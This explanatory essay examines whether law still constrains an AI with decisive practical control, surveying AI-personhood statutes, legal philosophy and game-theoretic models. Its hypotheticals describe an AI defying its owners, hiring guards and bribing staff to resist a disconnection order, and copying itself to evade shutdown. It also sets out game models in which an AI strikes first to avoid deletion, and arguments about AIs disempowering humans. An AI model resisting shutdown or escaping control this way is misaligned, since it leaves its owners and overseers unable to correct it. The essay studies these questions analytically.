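# Does legal recognition still matter once an AI holds decisive practical control?

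## The question and the terms it uses

Legal recognition is the acceptance by courts and officials that someone is a person, owns a thing or has authority to govern. Practical control is the ability to decide what happens to a resource or an institution, regardless of who legally owns or governs it. The same party usually has both. Lawyers and political theorists have long argued over what happens when someone has one without the other, and writers on artificial intelligence have extended the argument to cases where a machine has practical control.

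One side holds that law follows power, so courts and statutes could not constrain an AI that already had decisive practical control. The other side answers that such an AI would still depend on people to run machines, move money and carry out orders, and that people respond to the law. Much of the disagreement is about when, in a given scenario, human cooperation stops making a difference, and legal recognition with it.

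### A data centre and a court order

Suppose a company uses an AI system to run its three data centres. The AI schedules maintenance, buys electricity and orders spare parts. It also holds the credentials for the company's bank accounts, from which it pays four hundred staff each month. The company owns the buildings, the money and the AI itself. Then the directors find that the AI no longer follows their instructions. The bank and the electricity utility won't act without a court order, so the directors go to court, and the judge orders the AI disconnected.

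A very small version of the set-up exists. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes a San Francisco shop, opened in April 2026 as an experiment, where an AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices and hires the employees.

The judge cannot disconnect anything herself. At least four groups of people would have to act.

| Who | What the order requires | If they do it | If they do not |
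|---|---|---|---|
| Grid engineers at the utility | Cut the supply to the three sites | Backup generators start, and the AI runs until the diesel is gone | The sites run as before |
| Bank staff | Cancel the AI's credentials and give the accounts to a human signatory | The AI can no longer pay for fuel, parts or wages | The AI goes on paying everyone, including the people who are supposed to switch it off |
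| Police | Get the technicians past locked doors and any guards the AI has hired | Resistance at the gate costs some hours | Entry depends on the guards' goodwill |
| Technicians on site | Stop the generators, shut down the servers and look for copies | The AI stops, unless a copy runs somewhere else | Little changes until the fuel or the money runs out |

None of the four groups is certain to succeed alone, and each has reason to watch the others. A technician who shuts down a server hall may go unpaid if the bank leaves the AI in charge of the payroll. The AI might also offer double pay to anyone who stays at work. Guards will want to know whether the police are coming. A court order gives all these people the same public instruction at the same time, and much of the dispute is about whether that is enough to make them act.

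### Recognition, control and legitimacy

Legal recognition comes in three forms, and an entity can have one without the others.

Recognition as a *person* means that an entity can hold rights and duties and appear in court in its own name. Most legal systems have two kinds of person (Chesterman 2026, *From Slaves to Synths?*). Natural persons have the status because they are human, and juridical persons, such as corporations, have it because the law grants it. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard 2025) explains that the law can create and dissolve a corporation, whose rights last as long as they suit public policy, but only acknowledges a human being, whose basic rights, such as the right to life, a state may not withdraw. A proposal to "give an AI rights" could therefore mean a status that a legislature could later repeal, or one that no legislature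 could properly take away.

Recognition as an *owner* means that courts and officials treat a resource as belonging to the entity. In the example, a bank that recognised the AI as the owner of the accounts would need a reason to lock it out of them. Recognition as a *ruler* means that officials accept an entity's commands as binding law. If the AI issued rules for the town around its data centres and the town's judges applied them, the judges would be recognising it as a ruler, even if they still denied that it was a person. An ordinary corporation, by contrast, is recognised as a person and an owner but not as a ruler.

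The AI in the example has none of the three forms, but it has a great deal of practical control. This combination existed long before computers. Chesterman describes the Roman *peculium*, an arrangement that let a slave, who had no legal personality, act as more than a mere agent of his master.

*Decisive* practical control is practical control so extensive that no opponent could reverse it by force. The AI in the example falls well short of this, since a few police officers and an electrician could end its control in an afternoon. The term is related to "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to mean a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder achieve complete domination of the world. He used it to ask whether the first project to build a machine much more intelligent than people would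 get far enough ahead of its rivals to shape the future alone. Decisive practical control differs in that it is already held, rather than something its holder could achieve, and it may cover only one country or industry.

Both ideas are about winning a conflict, not about whether the winner can manage without the losers. An AI could be impossible to defeat and still need several thousand people to keep its electricity on.

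*Legitimacy* is people's belief that an authority has the right to be obeyed. Recognition depends instead on what courts and officials accept, so an authority can have one without the other. For example, judges may apply the decrees of a government that most of the population regards as a gang. In the data-centre case, a technician who believes that the judge has the right to give the order may pull the cables without being forced, while one who does not will probably wait for the police.

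### Three meanings of "irrelevant"

People who call law irrelevant in such a scenario may mean that law no longer restrains the AI. They may mean that recognition no longer gives the AI anything it wants, where "wants" need only mean that the system steers towards some outcomes rather than others. Or they may mean that law no longer changes what other people do. Some variations on the example show that establishing one of these claims does not establish the others.

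Suppose a court orders technicians to shut down an AI at three sites, but the AI has already copied itself to machines that it powers and guards with its own equipment. The technicians obey, and the AI keeps running elsewhere. No court can now stop it, although the law still changed what the technicians did. The AI also still has something to gain from legal recognition if the manufacturer of the chips it needs will ship only to a buyer that can own goods and be sued for the price.

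Suppose that the AI only keeps the servers running, and that its passwords already give it all the access it needs to do this. Recognition would be worthless to this system, because legal title to the buildings would add nothing and an offer of personhood would not change its behaviour. The law could also stop it easily, because the bank would cancel its credentials and the technicians would unplug the servers if a judge ordered them to.

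The last combination is harder to construct. The technicians, the bank and the police would all have to ignore the judgment, because the AI pays well or because they have stopped taking courts seriously. The law would then no longer restrain people, but it could still restrain the AI if the developers had trained the system to comply with court orders and the training held. In that case, the AI would shut itself down while the technicians did nothing. Legal recognition could also still have been useful to the AI if an automated payment system released money only to the registered owner of an account.

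This case needs such elaborate assumptions because a judgment or a title deed normally has its effect through people who act on it. If law stops influencing what people do, then in most realistic cases it will also stop restraining the AI, and recognition will stop being worth having. But an AI can be beyond restraint, or indifferent to recognition, while the people around it still obey the courts.

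### The legal position in December 2026

AI systems are legally property. Alexander and colleagues surveyed the law in 2025 and found that wherever it had ruled on the matter, AI systems were legal objects, unable to hold rights or duties. When an AI system causes harm, courts look for a person or company behind it. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, for example, the court divided the blame for a self-driving car's mistake among human and corporate actors. Occasional gestures toward legal recognition have had little substance. Saudi Arabia gave "citizenship" to a robot named Sophia in 2017, which Chesterman calls a publicity stunt.

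An AI therefore cannot own anything or make a contract in its own name, though it can make contracts for somebody else. Chesterman points to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute for American states, which makes deals concluded by software valid without treating the software as a person. In the example, the company is legally the payer of the wages the AI sends out and the party to any bad contract it makes for diesel. The owner also decides whether the system keeps running. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, note that the leaders of the company that owns an AI are legally entitled to make essentially all decisions about what happens to it. The judge's order is therefore doctrinally easy, because the AI has no rights to set against it.

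Several American states have gone further and ruled out AI personhood by statute. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) dates the first three such laws to 2022 in Idaho, 2023 in North Dakota and 2024 in Utah. Idaho's and Utah's laws prevent government entities from recognising an AI as a legal person, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which litigates on behalf of animals, has challenged Utah's law as a breach of the separation of powers, and the case was pending in June 2026.

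Tennessee is the fourth. Legilist's *SB 837* (2026) records the state's bill as enrolled on 9 April, with text that generally excludes software, hardware and machines of any type from the meaning of "person" in the state's code. AI Law Wiki's *Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor signed it. The Regulatory Review still listed the bill as pending in June, but that appears to be out of date. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?*, names the same four states and counts twelve with related bills since 2022. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026), a working paper that argues against AI personhood, also put the number of states with a prohibition at four or more in November.

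Ohio has only a proposal, House Bill 469, which would declare AI systems nonsentient and deny them personhood. It would also bar them from owning property, holding a leadership position in a business or bearing liability, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025). The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* shows that the bill was still in a House committee in April 2026. Its prospects look poor. On 9 November, Trau (2026) reported in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* that lawmakers would probably miss their December deadline for AI legislation in general. Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March. In September a Kentucky state representative announced another, as James (2026) reported in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

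*Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes a new type of company that an AI agent would manage day to day. The company could own property, take on debts and sue at the agent's direction. The company would be the legal person and would own any property, while the AI would direct it and own nothing. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State and Nay runs the firm leading the project, so neither is a neutral party.

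The draft, Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would also address disconnection by requiring every applicant to swear that it has the technical and operational ability to terminate its AI agent if officials suspend or revoke the permission. Quinn reported that no legislator had introduced the bill by 19 November. The chairman of the House Oversight Committee wrote to Delaware's governor in October to request documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

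The four enacted statutes govern legal recognition but barely regulate practical control. A company in Idaho or Utah that gave an AI control of its data centres and payroll would not be recognising it as a person by doing so.

### The two arguments

Some people think law would stop mattering once an AI held decisive practical control, because a judgment has no effect until someone with the means to compel obedience acts on it. Such an AI would hold those means or could defeat whoever held them, and it could pay, threaten or replace the engineers and clerks on whom judges rely. Salib and Goldstein, who reject this view, compare it to the realist school in international relations, which holds that states keep international law only as far as they wish to, because no world sovereign enforces it. By the same reasoning, no court could compel an AI that no state could defeat. Officials would adapt,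 judges would find grounds for calling the new authority lawful, and a statute denying the AI personhood would go unenforced. Chesterman similarly suggests that the question may one day be whether AI systems recognise us.

The opposing argument starts from the people in the table. A police force, a payroll and an electricity grid all consist largely of people who do what others expect of them, and an AI that could beat any army would still need somebody to replace a failed transformer. People decide whether to cooperate based partly on who they think has the right to command them and partly on what they expect everybody else to do. A public legal act can influence both, even without enforcement. In 1996, according to an essay in The Regulatory Review, Congress barred the federal disease-control agency from spending money to promote gun control. The law did not forbid research on gun violence,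 but funding for that research fell by 96 percent. Salib and Goldstein, who argue that rights to trade and own property would give humans and AIs a reason to keep the peace, likewise expect that judges would rarely set written law aside, even when they thought it wise to do so. On this view, law continues to matter for as long as the AI needs people. That need would end with what the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, meaning systems and machines that could maintain themselves and grow without human labour.

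## Theory: does law follow power or help to create it?

Long before anyone applied the idea to machines, legal philosophers argued that courts eventually accept whoever holds power. The English jurist John Austin put it especially bluntly in *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832).

### Austin: the sovereign is whoever people obey

Austin wanted to separate law from other things called laws, such as the laws of honour, fashion and physics. Law in his strict sense is a kind of command, and a command is a wish backed by the power and the intention to harm anyone who ignores it. The harm need not be large or likely. But even a sternly worded wish is not a command if the speaker cannot or will not do any harm.

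Austin traces commands to a sovereign, whom he identifies by two facts. Most of the society habitually obeys this person or body, and the sovereign does not habitually obey anyone else. A viceroy whose whole province obeys him fails the test, because he takes orders from his home government. Frederick the Great of Prussia passes it. As prince-elector of Brandenburg he had a feudal superior in the German Empire, but he did not habitually obey it and was "in a habit of thrashing its armies".

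This definition does not require legal title. Austin writes that an established government is "neither lawful nor unlawful" under the law of its own country, since that law exists only through the government's power. Even if people think the government it ousted had the better claim, the ousted government cannot enforce anything, and the law now in force makes trying to restore it a crime. The definition does not require willing obedience either. Austin counts a conqueror's government as a government even when its subjects submit only because they fear his army.

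He also holds that a law can bind only people its author has the power to reach. In the data-centre example, a judge orders a disobedient AI disconnected. On this view, if nobody could disconnect the AI, an order addressed to it would only express the judge's wishes. Her order to the technicians would still be law, because the police can reach them.

Austin admitted that his test was vague. He could not say how many people must obey, how often or for how long. He thought the English nation had split into two societies during the Civil War and become one again under Parliament after the fighting, but nobody could name the moment when that happened. Neutral states had the same trouble deciding when the rebels in Mexico had become its government. At such times, people do not yet know whom their neighbours will end up obeying. Austin's test does not help them, because it identifies the sovereign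 only after they have settled whom to obey.

### Kelsen: a legal order must work to be valid

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen thought that Austin had confused being forced with being bound. In *General Theory of Law and State* (1945), Kelsen points out that a bandit can make me hand over my cash, but his demand does not bind me. A command binds only if some further rule authorises the person who gives it. A statute authorises the judge who sends a thief to prison, and a constitution authorises the legislature that passed the statute. An older constitution may have authorised that one. The chain ends at a first constitution, which some assembly or usurper laid down. Lawyers simply presuppose that people ought to obey it, and Kelsen calls this presupposition the basic norm.

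Kelsen then separates validity from efficacy. A rule is valid if it binds people, whereas efficacy is a matter of fact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pure Theory of Law*, a rule is efficacious in Kelsen's sense if the relevant population generally follows it. The law against theft remains valid even when a thief escapes. But people must by and large obey and apply the legal order as a whole. If they stop, every rule in it loses its validity. Kelsen calls efficacy "a condition, not the reason" of validity. Statutes are valid because a legislature made them in the proper way, but only while the whole system works.

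Kelsen's example is a group that tries to overthrow a monarchy by force and set up a republic. If people come to behave mostly as the new order requires, lawyers presuppose a new basic norm and judge everyone's conduct by the republican constitution. If the attempt fails, the same acts are treason under the old constitution. Most ordinary law keeps its content after a successful revolution, but on his account the old rules about contracts or land are now valid because the new constitution adopts them. Courts later relied on this theory after real coups. *Jurisprudence of Successful Treason* (Mahmud, 1994) and *Unconstitutional Legality* (Peftinas, 2025) both trace the courts' reasoning mainly to Kelsen.

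Kelsen says that law cannot exist without power, which seems to support the view that law follows power, but the power he has in mind is people's obedience. Suppose an AI controlled every power station in a country while the population went on marrying, trading and suing under the old statutes. By Kelsen's test, the old legal order would still be valid, and the AI would resemble the thief who got away. To replace that order, the AI would need people to start living by its rules.

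A valid law can still fail to restrain an AI that holds decisive control, so the law's validity may be little help to anyone trying to switch the AI off. Lawyers can use Kelsen's theory to identify which rules count as law, but it doesn't settle whether those rules affect what a powerful party does.

### Hart: officials must already share a rule

H. L. A. Hart, an Oxford legal philosopher, criticized Austin's theory in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He imagined a king, Rex, whom everyone has obeyed for years. Rex dies, and his son Rex II gives his first order. Nobody has had time to form a habit of obeying Rex II, so if law depends on habitual obedience, the order is not yet law. Real monarchies avoid this gap because people already accept a rule about who succeeds, and that rule gives the new king authority immediately.

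Hart concluded that every legal system rests on what he called a rule of recognition, the standard by which officials decide what counts as law. British judges, for example, treat what the monarch enacts in Parliament as law. They regard this as the correct standard, not just one they happen to agree on, and they criticise a colleague who departs from it. For Hart this acceptance is a fact that can be observed in how courts work, whereas Kelsen's basic norm is something that lawyers presuppose. Ordinary citizens may obey out of fear alone, but the system needs officials who share the standard.

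The objection seriously weakens Austin's theory. A ruler who acts through officials cannot be the source of all their rules, because the officials must already agree on who the ruler is and which of his pronouncements to carry out. For example, an instruction to freeze a bank account reaches the clerk through several people, who must all agree on whose signature counts.

Hart's argument is a weaker objection to the broader claim that law follows power. He shows that power exercised through officials needs some shared acceptance, but this acceptance need not be widespread or admirable. Hart allowed that officials might accept the system out of self-interest, habit or a wish to do as others did, and that a small group that accepts the rules could use them to dominate everyone else. So a usurper might need to win over only a few hundred judges and commanders.

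### Hume, Weber and Sharp: rulers need help

In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), David Hume asked why the many submit so easily to the few. He reasoned that the governed have physical force on their side because there are more of them, so rulers must depend on opinion. He applied this even to military despots. A sultan of Egypt might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead his own soldiers by their opinions.

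Hume used "opinion" to mean three beliefs: that government is useful, that particular people have a right to power, and that particular people have a right to property. He knew that people also obey from greed, fear and affection, but he argued that these motives work only once a ruler already has some authority. Nobody expects a reward from someone who seems unlikely ever to be able to give one. A tyrant can do little by his own strength, so anyone who fears him is really afraid of what other people will do for him. Hume traced the rest of the tyrant's power to our own opinion or to "the presumed opinion of others". People may therefore obey a ruler they all privately detest, because each assumes that the others will obey.

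Hume also saw that legal recognition could help a party gain power. He observed that a class that owns much of a country's property can go centuries without a share in its government, because its members have no pretext for claiming authority and the public would not support them. But if the constitution gives that class even a small share of power, its members can gradually expand it, as the House of Commons did in England. By this reasoning, even a minor legal status might be very useful to a party that was already rich.

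In *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920, the German sociologist Max Weber argued that rule over a large population normally requires an administrative staff, and that the ruler has to keep the staff loyal. Pay helps, but Weber thought that a staff held together by pay alone would be unstable, and that rulers therefore try to build a belief in their legitimacy. He distinguished legitimacy based on tradition, a leader's personal charisma and legally enacted rules. Weber did not think that every ruler needed the public's consent. He noted that a ruler and staff with a strong common interest against the population can stop pretending to be legitimate in its eyes, although the staff still need a reason to obey the ruler.

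Gene Sharp, an American political scientist, turned this dependence into a strategy. In *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), he listed what rulers get from other people, including labour, skills, information, materials and the willingness of police and soldiers to punish. People supply these by obeying, so they can also withhold them. Sharp argued that if enough people do so for long enough, the ruler gradually loses power, including the power to punish them for refusing.

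Austin wrote that without people to make and enforce them, human laws would be "idle words scribbled on paper or parchment". He concluded that law is nothing without power behind it. Hume and Sharp would add that the power consists of people too. Their account leaves a practical difficulty, though. A clerk deciding whether to stop work on Monday may know that the ruler would fall if everybody did, but if she is the only one who stops, she will probably lose her job or worse.

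### Law as a way to coordinate

The clerk is in a coordination game, where each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do. Several recent theorists think law has much of its effect in such situations.

In *The Republic of Beliefs* (2018), the economist Kaushik Basu argues that a law can change behaviour only by changing what people, officials included, expect of one another. When parliament bans speeding, a driver slows down because she expects a police officer to stop her, and the officer stops her because he expects trouble from his superiors if he does not. Economists often model such a law as a change in payoffs, in which a fine makes speeding more expensive. But the fine depends on an officer stopping the car, a court upholding the penalty, and somebody punishing officers who take bribes instead. They could all have done the same things before parliament voted,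 and the statute added only words on paper.

In *What Is Law?* (2012), Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast modeled law without police. A seller deals with two buyers and may cheat either of them. A boycott hurts the seller only if both buyers join, but each has a private idea of what counts as cheating, so when they disagree, one boycotts alone and achieves nothing. If an institution publicly classifies conduct as wrongful or acceptable, the buyers can follow its classification and boycott together. The seller can foresee this and therefore behaves. Hadfield and Weingast used the model to explain why legal rules tend to be public, clear, general and stable, since people cannot coordinate on a rule they cannot find or predict.

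In *The Expressive Powers of Law* (2015), the American law professor Richard McAdams applied the idea of a focal point to law. A focal point is an outcome that people settle on because it stands out to all of them. Suppose two drivers approach a junction where the traffic lights have failed. Each would like to go first, but both want above all to avoid a crash. If a bystander steps into the road and waves one of them through, both have reason to comply, even though the bystander cannot punish either of them. McAdams argued that law often works this way, as well as through threats and its claim to legitimacy.

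Salib and Goldstein extend the argument to AI. They model people and AI systems that could trade peacefully. Lasting cooperation and mutual attack are both stable in this model because each side wants to match what the other does. They argue that giving AI systems the right to own property and make contracts would show that people intended to cooperate, and that the signal would be more credible if people had to give something up to send it.

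They also consider the legal scholar Robert Ellickson, who found that close-knit neighbours mostly settle disputes through informal norms and reputation and pay little attention to law. If people always coordinated that well, a statute would only describe what they were already doing. Salib and Goldstein reply that Ellickson's neighbours deal repeatedly with the same few people, while strangers in a large economy rely much more on formal rules. That seems right for banks and electricity companies, although in some control rooms a small group of engineers would surely settle the matter among themselves.

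### A game with a hundred officials

A small game makes the argument easier to check. Suppose a claimant, who might be a general, a politician or an AI, wants recognition as a country's ruler. There are 100 officials, including judges, police commanders, bank managers and grid engineers. Each decides whether to cooperate without seeing what the others choose. The claimant wins if at least 60 cooperate.

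| Official's choice | Payoff if the claimant wins | Payoff if the claimant loses |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −3 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

Backing a winner brings a modest reward, perhaps a promotion. The penalty for backing a loser is three times as large, because the old government will look for those who helped. Refusing is safe whichever side wins.

If the claimant's chance of winning is *p*, an official who cooperates can expect *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−3), or 4*p* − 3. Refusing yields 0, so cooperating is better only if *p* is above 75%. The official therefore refuses at a 60% chance, where cooperating has an expected loss of 0.6, but cooperates at 80%, where it has an expected gain of 0.2.

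An equilibrium is a set of choices that nobody would want to change alone. If all 100 officials cooperate, the claimant wins and each gets 1. Any official who refused would get 0, so nobody switches. If all 100 refuse, the claimant loses and each gets 0. Any official who cooperated would get −3, so nobody switches. No split is stable. If 70 cooperate, each of the other 30 would do better by cooperating, and if 40 cooperate, each of those 40 would do better by refusing.

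The same officials with the same payoffs can therefore put the claimant in power or keep the claimant out. The table does not include whether they like the claimant. The outcome depends entirely on what they expect of one another, and small changes in those expectations have large effects. If an official is ready to cooperate and thinks that each of her 99 colleagues has an independent 55% probability of doing so, the claimant has about a 21% chance of reaching 60. If that probability is 65%, the chance is about 89%. She breaks even when her colleagues' probability of cooperating is roughly 62%.

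A legal signal, meaning a public legal act that shows people what others are likely to treat as binding, can change the officials' decisions. Suppose each official gives the claimant a 60% chance of winning, so all of them are inclined to refuse. If the supreme court then announces on television that the claimant is the lawful ruler, and each official raises the estimate to 80%, all of them cooperate and the claimant wins. If the court instead announces that the claimant is a usurper, and the estimates fall to 30%, each official would expect to lose 1.8 by cooperating, so all of them refuse and the claimant loses.

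The judgment changes none of the payoffs, and the court needs no soldiers. An official who thinks the judges are fools will still follow their judgment if she believes her colleagues will, so it matters that the judgment is public. If the court sent each official a sealed letter and nobody knew that the others had received one, each would learn what the court thought but very little about what the other 99 would do.

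The claimant starts at a disadvantage. An official who gives it even odds expects to lose 1 by cooperating, and so refuses. The claimant therefore needs a signal strong enough to raise estimates of its chances above 75%, while its opponents need only keep people in doubt, which a court helps them do by saying nothing.

### Coercion in place of legitimacy

The claimant might threaten people instead of persuading them. Suppose a claimant who wins will punish everyone who refused, lowering each person's payoff by 2. The only change to the table is that the payoff for refusing a winner becomes −2.

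Refusing is now worth −2*p* on average. Cooperating is better if 4*p* − 3 is greater than −2*p*, so *p* must be above 50%. The official who gave the claimant a 60% chance used to refuse. Now she expects to lose 0.6 if she cooperates and 1.2 if she refuses, so she cooperates. She expects to be worse off than if the claimant had never appeared, and she may think that it has no right to rule, but it gets the same work from her as from an official who thinks it does.

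In this sense coercion can replace legitimacy. Without the penalty, the claimant had to use something like a favourable judgment or a good claim to the office to persuade officials that the others were very likely to comply. The penalty makes this persuasion unnecessary because the officials' existing estimates are now high enough. A heavier penalty lowers the threshold further, to 25% for a penalty of 8 and 10% for a penalty of 26.

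The threshold never reaches zero, however, because only a winner can punish. As in Hume's point about the tyrant, if all 100 officials refuse, the claimant loses and can punish nobody, however large the threatened penalty. Universal refusal is therefore still an equilibrium, and a legal signal can still lead people to it. If a judgment against the claimant cuts officials' estimates of the claimant's chance of winning from 60% to 30%, an official expects to lose 1.8 by cooperating and 0.6 by refusing, so she refuses despite the threat.

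The drop from 75% to 50% can also make the threat look more powerful than it is. If officials assume their colleagues decide independently, the break-even point moves only from about 62% to about 59%. The penalty makes a much bigger difference when everyone is unsure about a single shared fact, such as whether the army will split.

This changes if the claimant can punish people without the officials' help. If the payoff for refusing is −4 whether the claimant wins or loses, even an official who is certain that the claimant will lose prefers to cooperate, because the payoff for cooperating is −3. Universal refusal is then no longer an equilibrium, and no judgment can bring it about. Such a claimant must have force from outside the group of officials, such as a foreign army. Hume could leave this possibility aside because he was thinking of one man with only his own strength.

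### Where the cooperation argument runs out

The game assumes that the claimant needs 60 of the 100 officials. That number would fall with every official the claimant could replace with a machine, and if it reached zero, the claimant would win even if all 100 refused. Hume, Weber and Sharp explain how rulers depended on people in the societies they knew, but none of them shows that every possible ruler must. The argument gives a good reason to think that law can matter while people are needed, but it doesn't show how long that will be.

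On this theory, law is also not the only source of signals. The drivers obey McAdams's bystander even though he has no legal authority. Tanks outside the parliament are at least as public as a judgment, and they also convey information about penalties. Basu's argument supports the same conclusion, because if a statute works only by changing expectations, anything else that changes the same expectations will work as well. Suppose the court rules against the claimant at noon and estimates fall to 30%. At one o'clock the army's best-known general appears on television beside the claimant, and estimates rise to 80%. The officials cooperate, so the judgment has made no difference to the outcome.

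Law has some advantages over force in coordinating officials. A court can specify which bank must cancel which credentials by what time, while soldiers in the street show only that somebody is prepared to use force. Officials have also spent their careers following legal instructions and watching colleagues do the same, so they have good evidence about how others will react to the next one. That evidence can change quickly, and a court that officials have ignored twice will probably have trouble getting them to coordinate a third time. A usurper can also use the court's reputation by obtaining a favourable ruling.

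The sceptic's best point may be that judges are officials too. A judge who rules against a claimant and turns out to be wrong about who wins may lose her post or her liberty. If she waits until the outcome is clear and then upholds the winner, her judgment adds nothing to what people already know, and law has followed power. Even an early judgment matters only if the outcome is still in some doubt. Suppose a judgment can move everyone's estimate of the claimant's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, and there is no penalty for refusing. A judgment for the claimant then changes what officials do only if their estimate starts between 55% and 75%, and a judgment against only if it starts between 75% and 95%. If everyone already gives the claimant a 5% or a 99% chance, neither ruling would change what officials do.

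Salib and Goldstein similarly concede that the parties' underlying interests limit what law can achieve. But they expect law to influence AI companies, the police and, to some extent, domestic use of the military, even in a serious conflict with an AI.

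## Strategic arguments about humans and a powerful AI

In the game with a hundred officials, the claimant needed most of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that a sufficiently capable AI would need nobody, and that people's legal rights would then not protect them. They argue this in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Salib and Goldstein think that even a very capable AI might need people for a long time, and that law could help keep the peace while it did.

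### The city owned by mice

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city whose founders leave all the big decisions to ordinary mice, which vote by running over a board marked with the options. The law requires the human residents to obey the mice and gives the mice most of the property. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the humans would end up with almost all the real power. They think the arrangement is so unstable that the city's laws will later change, though they don't claim to know when or what form of government would follow. In their view, people who legally owned the Earth while far more capable machines ran it would be in the same position as the mice.

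Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even if AIs needed property law among themselves, two AIs could agree to respect each other's possessions and leave people out. They argue that robbing people need not make an AI look untrustworthy to other AIs, just as nobody concludes that a man is a thief because he takes eggs from a hen in his own barn. Two AIs might also be able to inspect each other's minds for honesty, or supervise the building of a third AI that both trusted. People could not join such deals, because they could not tell a trustworthy design from a fraudulent one. Yudkowsky and Soares also aren't sure that there would be several AIs of similar ability, since one might outpace the rest, or several might jointly build a single successor.

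The hen example also shows where the argument could fail. A stranger who took the hen's eggs would be a thief, because the farmer owns the hen. The law protects many people who cannot defend themselves, such as infants who inherit fortunes, because someone else can defend them and has a reason to. AIs might therefore respect human property if at least one powerful AI cared about people or needed them.

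The argument's premise is that people could no longer put up much of a fight or offer an AI anything worth trading for. The mice meet this condition from the start, since the city's water and electricity do not depend on them. If the lights stayed on only while the mice ran in their wheels, the humans might still cage them, but would have to keep them alive and running. The story is convincing for a world in which people have become useless to the machines, but much less so for one in which an AI still needs technicians to replace its servers.

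### Conflict under current law

Salib and Goldstein begin with an AI that still has something to lose. They model humans and AIs as two players, each a single decision-maker. The AI's goals partly conflict with people's, it can anticipate what people will do, and neither side can be sure of winning with few losses.

The law lets the AI's owner delete or retrain it, and the owner will often want to. A system whose goals overlap with the owner's by 40% is much less valuable to the owner than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%. The owner also gets the benefit of a shutdown, while the AI's retaliation could fall on anyone likely to take the owner's side. An AI cannot achieve its goals once it is switched off, so if it foresees the shutdown it has a reason to strike first, and people who foresee that have a reason to strike even sooner.

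In the model, each side either attacks or ignores the other. Humans can attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. An AI attack is anything that stops people from pursuing their own goals. The table lists the AI's payoff first and the humans' second.

| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI ignores people | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

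Only the order of the numbers matters. That order reflects the assumptions that an attacker can seize resources, that attacks destroy some of them, and that attacking is better than waiting to be attacked. If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If people ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AI therefore attacks in either case, and so do people. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side ends up with 1,000 when both could have had 3,000.

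Threats of punishment do not deter an AI that already expects deletion, because it has nothing further to lose. A bare right not to be deleted does not help much either. Salib and Goldstein model such a right as a transfer. When people exploit a passive AI, they get 5,000 and it gets nothing, so the law might move 1,500 from them to it. The AI would then rather obey, since it would get only 1,000 from a war, and people would still rather exploit it than leave it alone, since they keep 3,500. But if exploiting the AI were worth only 3,999 to begin with, transferring the necessary 1,000 would leave people with 2,999, which is less than they would get by leaving the AI alone. An AI left alone does best by attacking, so no transfer of any size would produce a stable peace. A promise to respect the right is also hard to believe, because people lose by keeping it.

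Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that different payoffs would change the result, and they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest kind of game to escape.

### Why a treaty fails and small contracts might not

No court could enforce the obvious remedy, an agreement not to destroy each other, because whichever side successfully broke it would leave no functioning court behind. Salib makes this point in *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, an episode of Daniel Filan's podcast on AI risk.

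A court can enforce an ordinary sale, though. Suppose a seller has goods worth 1 to her and 6 to a buyer, and they agree on a price of 3. If both keep the bargain, each ends up with 3. Without a court, either could cheat and get 5 while the other got nothing. Each expects the other to cheat, so they don't trade, and each is left with 1. A court makes a cheat pay damages and costs, which reduces the payoff from cheating to 2, so both keep the bargain.

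Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts of this kind with people. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. The AI would also need the right to own property, since otherwise its owner could take what it earned. It would need the right to sue for damage too, so that people couldn't demand better terms by threatening to destroy it. The law would in effect recognise the AI as a person and an owner, without giving it authority to govern.

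A sale is worth only 3 to each side, compared with 5,000 for a successful attack, but an attack ends the game, while trade can continue. After 1,667 sales, each side has gained 5,001, more than a successful attack would have brought.

The model counts a sale in the distant future as worth the same as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later sales would generally only mean that peace took more rounds to become the better choice. But discounting can make attacking better however long trade lasts. If each round is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series of sales adds up to only 3,000, which is less than the payoff from attacking. The same is true if the AI sees a 0.1% chance in each round that trade will end for good. For peace to be the better choice, that chance must be below one in 1,667. With one sale a day, the AI would have to expect trade to last more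 than four and a half years on average. The payoffs are invented, so these figures are not estimates, but they show that peace in the model depends on how long the AI expects people to remain useful.

Salib and Goldstein cite two studies as evidence that trade discourages violence. One found that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less interfaith conflict today. The other, a randomised trial, found that Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. Both studies concern people who expected to keep living beside one another, which is in doubt for humans and a powerful AI.

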